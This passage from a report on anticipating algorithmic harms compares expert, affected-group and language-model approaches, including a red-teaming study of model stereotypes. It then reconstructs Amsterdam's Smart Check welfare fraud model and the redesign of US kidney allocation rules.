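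The skin example also shows why majority votes are a bad way to look for harms. If each rater has a 20% chance of noticing a mistake, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three raters will notice it, but only a 10% chance that two or more will. A team that acts only on majority votes will discard most of what its most observant raters find. But a team that investigates every report from a consumer will look into nearly half of all ratings.

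Which group reported more problems also depended on the questions. Across seven sets of questions designed to bring out bias, physicians reported it in 14% of ratings and equity experts in 13%. Equity experts more often flagged inaccuracy and a lack of inclusiveness in answers about American health disparities, while physicians reported more bias than equity experts in answers to everyday health searches. The groups therefore seem to notice different things, even where their totals are similar.

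### Should testers belong to the group at risk?

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, studied people with a more specific connection to the harm than consumers in general. They recruited 225 people for a red-teaming exercise at Google, in which each tester tried to make a language model break a rule. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target, such as women or Asian men. Half of the attacks on each group came from members of that group and half from outsiders.

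Members of the target group were no better at provoking the model. The difference in success between them and outsiders was not statistically significant.

Annotators from the target group judged the results differently from outsiders. They said that the model had broken the rule in 45% of the conversations they read. The paper gives two figures for outsiders, 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The table also gives 41% for each of the two rules, hate speech and stereotypes, so the combined figure should be close to 41%, and the gap between the groups is probably nearer to five percentage points than to 15. Most of the gap comes from hate speech, where members of the group reported a violation in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

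The annotators' written reasons are more informative than the totals. People from the target group more often objected when the model alluded to their group or repeated a "positive" stereotype. People outside the group more often objected when a user said something offensive and the model failed to challenge it. They were more willing to excuse the model if it had refused or added a disclaimer. A panel drawn from only one of these groups would have missed some of these objections.

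Belonging to a group probably helps people more to think of a harm and recognise it than to provoke one they have been told to look for. Weidinger and colleagues told every tester which group to target and which rule to break. Testers from outside that group therefore didn't have to think of the harm themselves, so the study doesn't show that outsiders can find harms just as well. When students in India listed stereotypes without such instructions, they added hundreds of identity terms that earlier researchers had left out.

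The model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. The researchers found this without relying on either kind of tester to notice it, by comparing results across thousands of conversations in which the instructions combined race and gender at random. The average tester held about 37 conversations, many of them on unrelated rules, and could hardly have spotted the pattern alone. This fits the prediction that affected people will miss harms that show up only in aggregate data.

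Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their tests with those of conversations that real users had flagged as unsatisfactory. Advice and recommendations accounted for 30% of the flagged conversations but only 1% of the tests. A cluster about gender and race bias made up 2% of the flagged conversations and 25% of the tests.

The testers were told to look for bias, so this comparison isn't a fair test of their foresight. Users' complaints are also an incomplete record. Someone who gets worse career advice from a model because of their name has no other answer to compare it with, and so no reason to complain. Still, the comparison suggests that a red team can spend months on harms that users rarely report and almost no time on the ones they report most.

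### Language models as assistants

Panels cost money and take weeks to organise, whereas a language model can produce a list of harms in seconds. AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023, was one of the first tools to use language models this way. It describes how a planned AI system might harm each of its stakeholders. According to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), such tools follow a fixed reasoning structure so that they list diverse harms. Tantalaki and colleagues cite AHA! among tools that can point out harms even experienced developers might overlook.

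*Farsight* (2024) tests a similar tool for people who are writing prompts for a new AI application. Those who used it thought of significantly more harms than they did with existing resources, and the harms were of about the same quality. Some of the tool's suggestions were about people who would never use the application, such as students who might feel left behind because they don't have a maths tutoring app. Several participants thought this kind of harm was crucial, but others saw no reason to consider people who weren't using the AI.

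*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams that had a language model with teams that didn't. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed either a chatbot companion or a system for monitoring and allocating kidneys. The assisted teams could ask the model, GPT-4.1, for hints, further ideas, past incidents or help sorting their notes.

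For the chatbot, assisted teams came up with 48% more "impacts", but this figure includes benefits and remedies. Benefits rose from 29 to 68, while risks rose only from 80 to 96. Specialists in law or AI engineering rated the assisted teams' risks as slightly more plausible and more severe, but no more original. For the kidney system, risks rose from 42 to 46, and the assisted teams' risks were more specific to that system but no more plausible or severe.

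These differences come from very few teams. Three assisted teams discussed the chatbot and two discussed the kidney system, with the same number of unassisted teams for comparison. One unusually talkative team could account for an extra 16 risks.

Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people thought of were more often systemic and long-term, while the model's suggestions were mostly about what an AI system might get wrong. This is the most relevant result for choosing between people and models, but it comes from the researchers' reading of the lists, not from a count. The participants were graduates whom the researchers had asked to think like developers, so patients waiting for a kidney might have produced a different list.

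The participants' comments support using a model to prompt people's own thinking. They found it helpful when they ran out of ideas, and some wanted to finish their own list before looking at the model's. In earlier workshops, a version that offered ideas unprompted every few minutes had annoyed people, and one participant called it patronising. The final version offered ideas only when people asked, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it.

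But one participant said that when time was short the team became "less critical of what the tool said". People in the assisted chatbot teams also ended up less anxious about the product and more willing to recommend it to a friend. They may have felt reassured because they had found good remedies, or because a long list of risks felt like progress. The study can't show which.

### Learning from past incidents

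A language model may suggest plausible harms that have never happened to anyone. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) instead search for real incidents that could recur in a new product. Their system holds 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. For a digital wallet, for example, it retrieved a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The two products have little in common, but a similar leak from a wallet would expose people's receipts.

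The system ranks incidents by how many features they share with the product and by how similar the descriptions are. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, chose the system's recommendation over one based only on similar wording in 86% of comparisons. But GPT-4o had also labelled the features and supplied the relevance scores used to train the system. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its choices and agreed with 86% of them, though this agreement doesn't show that the recommended incidents would happen again.

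The system was built from thousands of real incidents, and its original features included a product's target users but not other people the product might affect. Tang and colleagues then tried it with 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers familiar with AI. Participants wanted the comparison to take account of vulnerable groups, such as children and elderly people, as well as local law and any existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 features in response.

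GPT-4o preferred the system's recommendations in 86% of comparisons before the change and 91% after it. The researchers had revised the judging criteria as well as the features, so the rise doesn't prove that the recommendations improved. Participants rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens, but there was no control group, and people who spend up to two hours thinking about risk might rate their plans more highly whatever tool they use.

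A search through past incidents also misses harms that nobody recorded. Teams can use it to anticipate leaks and offensive output, which people notice, more easily than to anticipate a hiring tool that rejects carers without anyone noticing.

Language models can also help with testing. Pfohl and colleagues used Med-PaLM 2 to write 3,558 new questions based on 121 existing ones. Raters generally reported less bias in the answers to these than in answers to questions written by people. With so many questions, a lower rate could still produce more biased answers in total. But the new questions are all variations on the original 121, so they are unlikely to reveal problems unrelated to those.

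The table sets the main studies against the four requirements.

| Study | Same system for every group | Separate groups | Check against later harms | Count of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Diakopoulos | No, only a general list from experts | No | No | No |
| Pfohl and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only a comparison of topics with users' complaints | No |
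| Govers and colleagues | Yes | Yes, teams with and without a model | No | Only ratings of plausibility |
| Tang and colleagues | No, people chose their own products | No | No | No |

Mechanical Turk workers commented on the 745 government tools between June 2019 and January 2022. Researchers could still fill one of these gaps by comparing those comments with the audits, complaints and news reports from the years since. They could also give the same descriptions of the tools to a panel of experts, to people the tools affect and to a language model. The model would need careful handling, because its training data might include news about what the tools later did.

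### Language models as stand-ins

Some researchers go further and ask a model to play the participants. For example, a city could tell a model to answer as a single mother on benefits, then as a newly arrived refugee, and collect hundreds of simulated interviews in an afternoon.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that language models asked to answer as members of an identity group give less varied answers than real members do. This is a serious weakness in a search for harms, because the useful answer often comes from an unusual member of the group. Suppose one applicant in ten has irregular payslips and would notice that the welfare model treats a missing payslip as suspicious. Interviewing twenty real applicants gives an 88% chance of finding at least one who notices. If the language model always answers as a typical applicant with regular payslips, 1,000 simulated interviews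 will not reveal the problem.

A city could ask a language model for less typical characters, such as an applicant with irregular payslips, but only if someone already knows that payslips matter. The same problem would have arisen in the housing study. A model could probably produce the point that some homeless people avoid hospitals, because much has been written about it, but it is less likely to have information about how hospitals in that county treat people.

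Newer models will reduce some of these problems. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are far behind the best models of late 2026, which may well identify more systemic and long-term risks. But greater ability doesn't give a model access to facts that nobody has written down.

The obvious way to check whether a simulation is accurate is to interview real people and compare the answers. For a single project, this removes most of the saving, because the city then has the real interviews anyway. It makes more sense if the city can check a simulation once and reuse it for several similar systems, although the city would be assuming that the new systems raise no new issues.

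Agnew and colleagues (2024) examined what research loses when language models replace participants. Besides providing information, a real applicant can refuse to take part, question the purpose of the system, or contact the city six months later to ask what it changed. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, a simulation can't give them that say, however accurate its answers are.

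The best argument for simulated participants is that many projects would otherwise consult nobody. A small charity with no budget for interviews may get a few useful warnings from a language model. But an organisation that can afford real interviews might skip them and describe the simulation as consultation.

A language model is more useful for preparing interviews than for replacing them. The city could test its interview questions on a language model first, to avoid wasting applicants' time on confusing questions. It could also ask the language model who else the system might affect, as Tantalaki and colleagues did. For the welfare model, the answer might include landlords, interpreters, debt advisers and the applicants' children, and the city could then talk to some of them.

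## What did welfare recipients foresee in Amsterdam's fraud algorithm?

Amsterdam tested a real system much like the invented welfare model. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to pick out the welfare applications that most needed investigation. It asked a council of benefit recipients and advocates for advice, and the council told it to stop. The city ran a pilot anyway, found new biases and cancelled the project. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reconstructs what happened. The journalists, from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, had access to the model.

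### A model trained on past investigations

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. City officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

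Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The city itself had used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, gender and parenthood as risk factors.

Smart Check used 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each variable adds to a score. A score above 0.56 would flag an application for further investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public list of government algorithms called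 the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the application.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The labels recorded the conclusions of city staff, which the city admitted were subjective. If staff had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could learn the same bias. The past cases were also unusual, because staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports.

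### The council's advice

The Participation Council represented people on benefits and had up to 15 members. It could advise the city but not overrule it, so its role was consultation in the sense used earlier. In autumn 2021, city staff explained the model's purpose, data and variables to the council and answered questions. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

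The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections from the council. The council thought that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also objected to the city running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The objection about age was the most specific. As in the housing study, people without technical training spotted a problem with an input once somebody told them what the inputs were. The city removed age and some other variables that could introduce bias. This makes the warning hard to assess, because nobody knows how the model would have treated older or younger applicants with age included. Leaving out a variable doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Nationality was never one of the 15 variables, but the first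 bias test still found a large gap between nationalities.

The objection about personal data was based on a fraud rate of about 3% of applications. At that rate, the city would score 97 honest applicants to find three dishonest ones. This comparison is slightly unfair to the city, because it was also looking for honest mistakes that might later leave people in debt, and caseworkers read every application anyway. But whether the extra intrusion was worth it is a question of values that a pilot could have only partly settled.

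The worry about democratic control proved justified. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking for its approval.

The city removed variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it refused the main request, which was to stop, and the Participation Council withdrew from the project about six months after the first briefing. Paul de Koning, a consultant who later managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thinks members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. He may be right that no redesign would have won them over, but they objected to the system's purpose as well as its design, and a better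 design would not have addressed their objection to its purpose.

### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

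According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of all Dutch applicants. This measure, the false positive share, was the one the city had chosen to equalise. The gap in false positive rates was wider, at 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% for Dutch applicants. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, as 39.60% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33.33% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants.

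Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group that needed no investigation. That share is about 40% for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88) and about 53% for Dutch applicants (13.70 / 25.86). City staff had therefore labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and about 47% of the Dutch cases as worth investigating.

That difference might mean that non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms are harder in a second language, or that staff judged them more harshly, but the figures can't show which. Both shares are also far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged and much closer to the share in the training data, so they are a poor guide to the risk an ordinary applicant faced.

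The last two columns of the table show why the measures conflict. They give calculations of what would happen to non-Dutch applicants if the city matched them to Dutch applicants on one measure at a time.

| | Dutch, as tested | Non-Dutch, as tested | Non-Dutch, with the Dutch false positive share | Non-Dutch, with the Dutch error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 41.1% | 36.9% |
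| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 28.2% |
| Share of cases worth investigating that the model flags | 44.4% | 59.2% | 45.9% | 44.4% |

The third column of figures shows what would happen if the city flagged fewer non-Dutch people until their false positive share was also 13.7%, assuming a third of the remaining flags were still wrong. The model would then be fair by the city's chosen measure, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position. This is because wrongly flagged people would make up the same share of both groups, but a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as having nothing to investigate.

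In the last column, the model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but Dutch applicants now fare worse on two other measures. The model wrongly flags 13.7% of them, compared with 10.4% of non-Dutch applicants, and a much larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants are wrong.

Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole. As with the invented welfare model, an imperfect model can't satisfy every fairness measure when the groups' base rates differ, so the city had to decide which kind of unfairness mattered most.

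### Reweighting the data

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, staff labelled 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases as worth investigating. If each of those 60 cases counts as 0.83 of a case and each of those 40 as 1.25, both groups have a weighted total of about 50. The remaining 40 non-Western cases count as 1.25 each and the remaining 60 Western cases as 0.83, so they also total about 50 in each group. Treating a non-Western nationality, or a variable that stands in for it, as a sign of trouble then no longer improves the model's predictions in training.

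This worked well on the earlier applications, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. The city also found the model about 20% more accurate than its caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, so the bias against men remained, and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially.

### Experts on both sides

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, whose contract cost €35,000, all approved the project. Approval from a data protection body mostly concerns whether an organisation handles personal data properly, so it doesn't necessarily mean anyone looked hard for unfair error rates.

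Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, disagreed with them. He had informally advised the city on its AI systems for nearly two years, but Smart Check reached him only in February 2023, almost a year after the Participation Council's letter. He thought the project had unfixable flaws.

His most useful technical point was that reweighting might make the model fair to migrants on average but leave it unfair to people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as migrant women. For example, suppose the model wrongly flagged 8% of migrant men and 20% of an equal number of migrant women. The average would be 14%, about the same as for Dutch applicants in the first test, so checking by nationality alone would not reveal the problem.

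He also warned that such biases would be hard to detect, and a simple calculation supports this. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations. The pilot eventually covered nearly 1,600 applications, or about 50 for each combination if spread evenly. As calculated earlier, an analyst needs about 200 sound applications from each group to detect even a doubling of the false positive rate from 10% to 20%.

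In November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to stop. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. The council had said something close to this 20 months earlier. The council and de Zwart asked whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all, while the city's advisers approved a project whose purpose the city had already chosen, so the disagreement was not really between laypeople and experts.

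### What the pilot found

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on real applications, and the bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because the model was trained on cases in which more than half needed investigation. If only 70 of 1,000 new applications needed investigation, and the model kept the error rates it had for Dutch applicants in the table, it would flag 31 of those 70 and 240 of the other 930. The real result was probably less extreme, since ordinary applications tend to look less suspicious than ones investigators have already singled out. A higher threshold would have reduced the number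 of flags.

The reversal is harder to explain, but it may have come partly from the investigators who checked the flags. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator judges it wrong, so a change in who made those judgments, or how, could change the measured bias even if the model stayed the same.

The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, according to which the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is difficult to reconcile with the journalists' finding that the model wrongly flagged too many people. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats most groups more equally than caseworkers do.

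However, "inconclusive" may fairly describe the gap between men and women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would do so about one time in 30. A larger pilot would have given a clearer answer, but it would also have wrongly flagged more people.

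The sources also disagree about the pilot's dates and the caseworkers' role in it. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. According to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, but the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If the model did replace the caseworkers, the city could compare it only with their earlier record, not with their decisions on the same applications.

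The journalists' analysis also has limits. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' code and sent back totals. When they ran it, the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences didn't change the main findings.

De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The city council agreed the following April, though *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024. The city had spent roughly €500,000, not counting Deloitte's fee.

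The openresearch.amsterdam page says citizen participation was crucial in developing the model, which is fair with regard to the choice of variables. But the advice to stop dated from March 2022, and the alderman acted only after the pilot, because the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

### The group nobody checked

Neither the council's reported reasons nor de Zwart's objections mention parents. After the journalists published their investigation, a city spokesperson confirmed that the city hadn't tested for bias against parents either. The journalists found that the original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that reweighting it made it fairer to migrants but widened this gap.

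The omission is surprising, because every victim of the childcare scandal was a parent and Amsterdam's old scorecard had counted parenthood as a risk factor. People may have remembered the scandal mainly as a case of ethnic profiling. The city had the data to check for this gap, since it later ran the journalists' test. If a council member had asked it to compare parents with other applicants, the analysts could have found the gap before the pilot.

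### Were the caseworkers any fairer?

Bias remained after the city stopped Smart Check. The city had measured its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that did badly in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's objections apply to them too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold algorithms to a higher standard.

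This is a good reason to doubt that rejecting a biased model leaves applicants with a fair process. It is a weaker defence of Smart Check, which showed a similar pattern of bias in live use and was hardly more accurate. The best argument for the project is that measured bias is easier to correct. The city had at least tried to correct the model, but it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

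Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, was unmoved by the discovery about caseworkers, because the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. A bias test would not have produced either idea, because it compares a model with caseworkers on a problem the city has already chosen.

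National and international bodies have since moved closer to the council's position. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination called for a halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further, recommending that states ban risk profiling in social security. It argues that technical fixes can never fully remove the bias, because the data reflect inequalities in society. But caseworkers learn from the same society, so this argument doesn't show that their selection is fairer than an algorithm's.

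### What happened to the council

In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to the municipality's published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The abolition was proposed about two weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot, but the decision does not connect the two.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for the old council's successor. The new council has six to 12 members and can still only advise. The city must expressly weigh its advice if it arrives within six weeks of a request, or ten with an extension. The old council took about six months from its first briefing on Smart Check to its final letter, so a similar deliberation could now end too late for the city to have to weigh the advice. Former members of the old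 council cannot join the new one. The city says limited terms give other people a turn, but the rule also keeps out the people who know most about how Smart Check went wrong.

### Who foresaw which harm

Van der Vliet says the council had feared a discriminatory system from the start, but the city could not have known from that general fear which groups to compare. The table therefore gives a person or a test credit only for identifying the specific harm.

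| Harm | Who foresaw or first found it | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats age as a sign of risk | Council | Removed age |
| The city uses too much personal data to find a few irregularities | Council | Used fewer variables but went ahead |
| Residents and politicians have too little control | Council | Told the elected council about the project only in March 2023 |
| Wrong flags fall more often on non-Dutch and non-Western applicants | First bias test | Reweighted the training data |
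| Wrong flags fall more often on men | First bias test | Made no correction |
| Equal averages hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women | Expert (de Zwart), as a possibility | Went ahead with the pilot |
| Wrong flags fall more often on women and Dutch nationals | Pilot | Stopped the project |
| More people face investigation, with little gain in accuracy | Pilot | Stopped the project |
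| Wrong flags fall more often on parents | Nobody in time; journalists found it afterwards | Never tested for it |

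## What did public participation catch and miss in US kidney allocation?

The US rules for allocating donated kidneys that took effect in December 2014 followed more than ten years of hearings, simulations and public comments. Amsterdam's process was much smaller, with its Participation Council meeting city staff three times and then writing a letter. David Robinson, who studies how public bodies govern algorithms, reconstructed the US process from interviews and thousands of pages of documents. He described it in a talk at the research institute Data & Society and later in a book, *Voices in the Code*. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), he interviewed ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee, so his account may lean towards insiders' views.

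### A formula that anyone can read

The system uses a points formula, not machine learning. When a donor dies, software sorts the compatible candidates into categories, such as children who live nearby, and ranks the people in each category by points. A few inputs are statistical predictions, such as how long a kidney will probably last, but a committee wrote the public rules that combine them.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for all donated organs. Its *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) lists the points used to rank candidates for a kidney. A candidate gets one point for each year of waiting, four for having once donated an organ, and up to 202 for having antibodies that would attack most donors' kidneys. People can develop these antibodies after a pregnancy, a transfusion or an earlier transplant. Suppose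 one woman has waited six years and has no such antibodies. She has 6 points. Another has waited three years and has antibodies against 92% of donors. She gets 3 points for waiting and 6.71 for her antibodies, a total of 9.71, so she ranks higher if a kidney suits both women.

Patients have more formal power in US kidney allocation than they had in Amsterdam. Under the network's bylaws, transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rules. They also had better information than the Amsterdam council, which had to write its letter before anyone had tested the model for bias. A separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulated the proposals and published charts of who would gain and lose. Robinson thinks this shared analysis made an informed debate possible, because otherwise every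 group would have needed its own statisticians.

### Should the kidney go to whoever gains most?

The old rules ranked candidates mostly by waiting time. A young person could receive an old kidney that soon failed, while a kidney that might have lasted decades went to someone with a few years to live. In 2004 the network's board told a subcommittee to examine how new rules might use survival benefit. The first major proposal used "life years from transplant" (LYFT), an estimate of how much longer a candidate would live with a particular kidney than on dialysis.

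In February 2007 the network held a public forum on LYFT in Dallas. Simulations of the plan showed that people in their twenties would receive 23% of kidneys instead of 7%, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told the forum that he had looked after himself and run marathons, and his kidneys had lasted into his fifties. He argued that the plan would punish him for not having needed a transplant when he was younger, and might one day do the same to his daughters, who had inherited the disease.

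The simulations had already shown that older people would lose out. Grawe added a reason for thinking this unfair, which the simulations couldn't provide.

The effect of his speech is harder to judge. Robinson told the Data & Society audience that the network abandoned the plan after the Dallas meeting. But *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), OPTN's request for public comments, still included LYFT, and the idea came up again at another forum in 2009. In a later panel discussion, published in *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), Robinson dates the debate over LYFT to 2004–2009 and credits many patients and advocates. OPTN's 2012 proposal gives a different reason for dropping LYFT: each candidate's priority would have changed from one kidney to the next, and transplant programmes doubted they could keep everyone's medical checks up to date. Both reasons may have contributed to the decision.

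Friedewald (2013), the committee's chair, explained the drawback of the choice to the board in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*.

| Rule | Projected gain in life-years, per year of transplants | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
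| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

The rule the board adopted was projected to produce about 17,400 fewer life-years than LYFT for each year of transplants, or about 1.6 years per recipient, given roughly 10,700 recipients a year in the simulations. The projections are rough, though. *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update* (Friedewald, 2011) had projected a gain of 18,540 life-years for an early version of longevity matching, before the committee added other changes.

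Adults aged 35 or under, who would have gained most from LYFT, made up only 11% of the waiting list, while people over 45 made up 72%. An open meeting of patients would probably have favoured older candidates even if everybody had argued only for their own interests.

### What the lawyers decided

In early 2011 the committee put forward a compromise known as the 20/80 proposal. The best 20% of kidneys would go first to the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival. The other 80% would go first to people within 15 years of the donor's age.

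According to the official projections in American Medical News (2011), this plan would have reduced the share of transplants going to people aged 65 and over from 16% to 11% and raised the share going to people aged 18 to 34 from 11% to 18%. Robinson nevertheless describes it as keeping everyone's chance of a kidney about the same.

Commenters raised concerns about age matching, and patients had made age a central issue from 2007 onwards, but a legal objection seems to have been decisive. Without it, the 20/80 proposal might well have gone through. Stanford HAI reports that the government argued the plan violated the Age Discrimination Act, which applies to programmes that receive federal money. According to OPTN's proposal, the committee consulted legal experts and dropped age matching because it might look like discrimination.

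The final rule kept the first half of the compromise. The best 20% of kidneys are still offered to the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival before most other patients. A few groups, such as children and people with very high antibody levels, come ahead of them. The formula for expected survival uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. For most other kidneys, waiting time remains the main factor.

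Critics made the same charge against this version because it deliberately gives better kidneys to younger people (Eidelson 2013, *Yale Law Journal*). The committee's own figures partly support them. About 97% of candidates aged 18 to 25 fell into the priority group, compared with 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody over 55. A 50-year-old could just about qualify, but the formula gives a worse score to someone with the same medical history who is 54, as Grawe was in Dallas.

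According to Friedewald's slides, the survival formula drew 16 comments, some of them about age. More than 90,000 people were on the waiting list at the time. The committee did not change the formula.

### Unfairness that the committee did correct

Some of the largest improvements in fairness came from issues that drew less attention than age. Candidates with no antibodies against potential donors received about 17 compatible offers a year, while those with antibodies against practically every donor received 0.09, or about one every 11 years. The old rules gave a flat four points to anyone above 80% on the antibody scale. This was far too little for the hardest-to-match candidates and too much for those just above 80%, who received transplants more than twice as often as people with no antibodies. Patients could know that they weren't getting offers, but finding that the bonus was helping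 the wrong people required national data. The committee replaced the flat bonus with a sliding scale, and nobody who commented opposed the change.

Waiting time was also unfair to people with poor access to healthcare. It used to start when a transplant programme listed a patient, so patients whose doctors referred them late lost years of waiting time. The committee proposed counting from the first day of dialysis if that came earlier. Eight comments and two of the network's regions opposed this, and one committee member suggested a cap on the extra time. The network's Minority Affairs Committee strongly supported the change. An analysis found that a cap would mostly hurt minority candidates, and the proposal was adopted unchanged. Robinson reports that the gap in transplant rates between racial groups narrowed greatly after 2014.

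Some people brought both kinds of knowledge to these debates. The system had once relied heavily on matching tissue types, which tended to send kidneys to recipients of the donor's own race. Kidney failure is about three times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, so the reliance on matching left many Black patients waiting. According to Robinson, many of the clinicians who pushed to reduce the role of tissue matching were African American.

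### Borders that stayed in place

A kidney in the United States usually went first to someone in the donation service area where the donor died. Median waits in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. The registry compared factors that shouldn't affect a person's chance of a transplant, including education and ethnicity, and found that the donation area made the largest difference.

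Robinson found that geography hardly came up in the debate, although the 2012 proposal lists unequal access by location among the old system's main faults, and the committee had simulated national sharing. The proposal extended sharing for a few groups, such as people with very high antibody levels, but did not change the boundaries between areas. Patients who could pay for the medical tests and short-notice travel already knew they could get around these boundaries by legally registering in several areas. Robinson gives the example of Steve Jobs, who went to Tennessee.

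The issue had therefore been foreseen but was left off the agenda, which Robinson attributes to a lack of political will. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a patient in New York who urgently needed a lung, went to court because a lung from a donor just across the border in New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient there before it was offered to her. Within days the network replaced the boundaries for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital.

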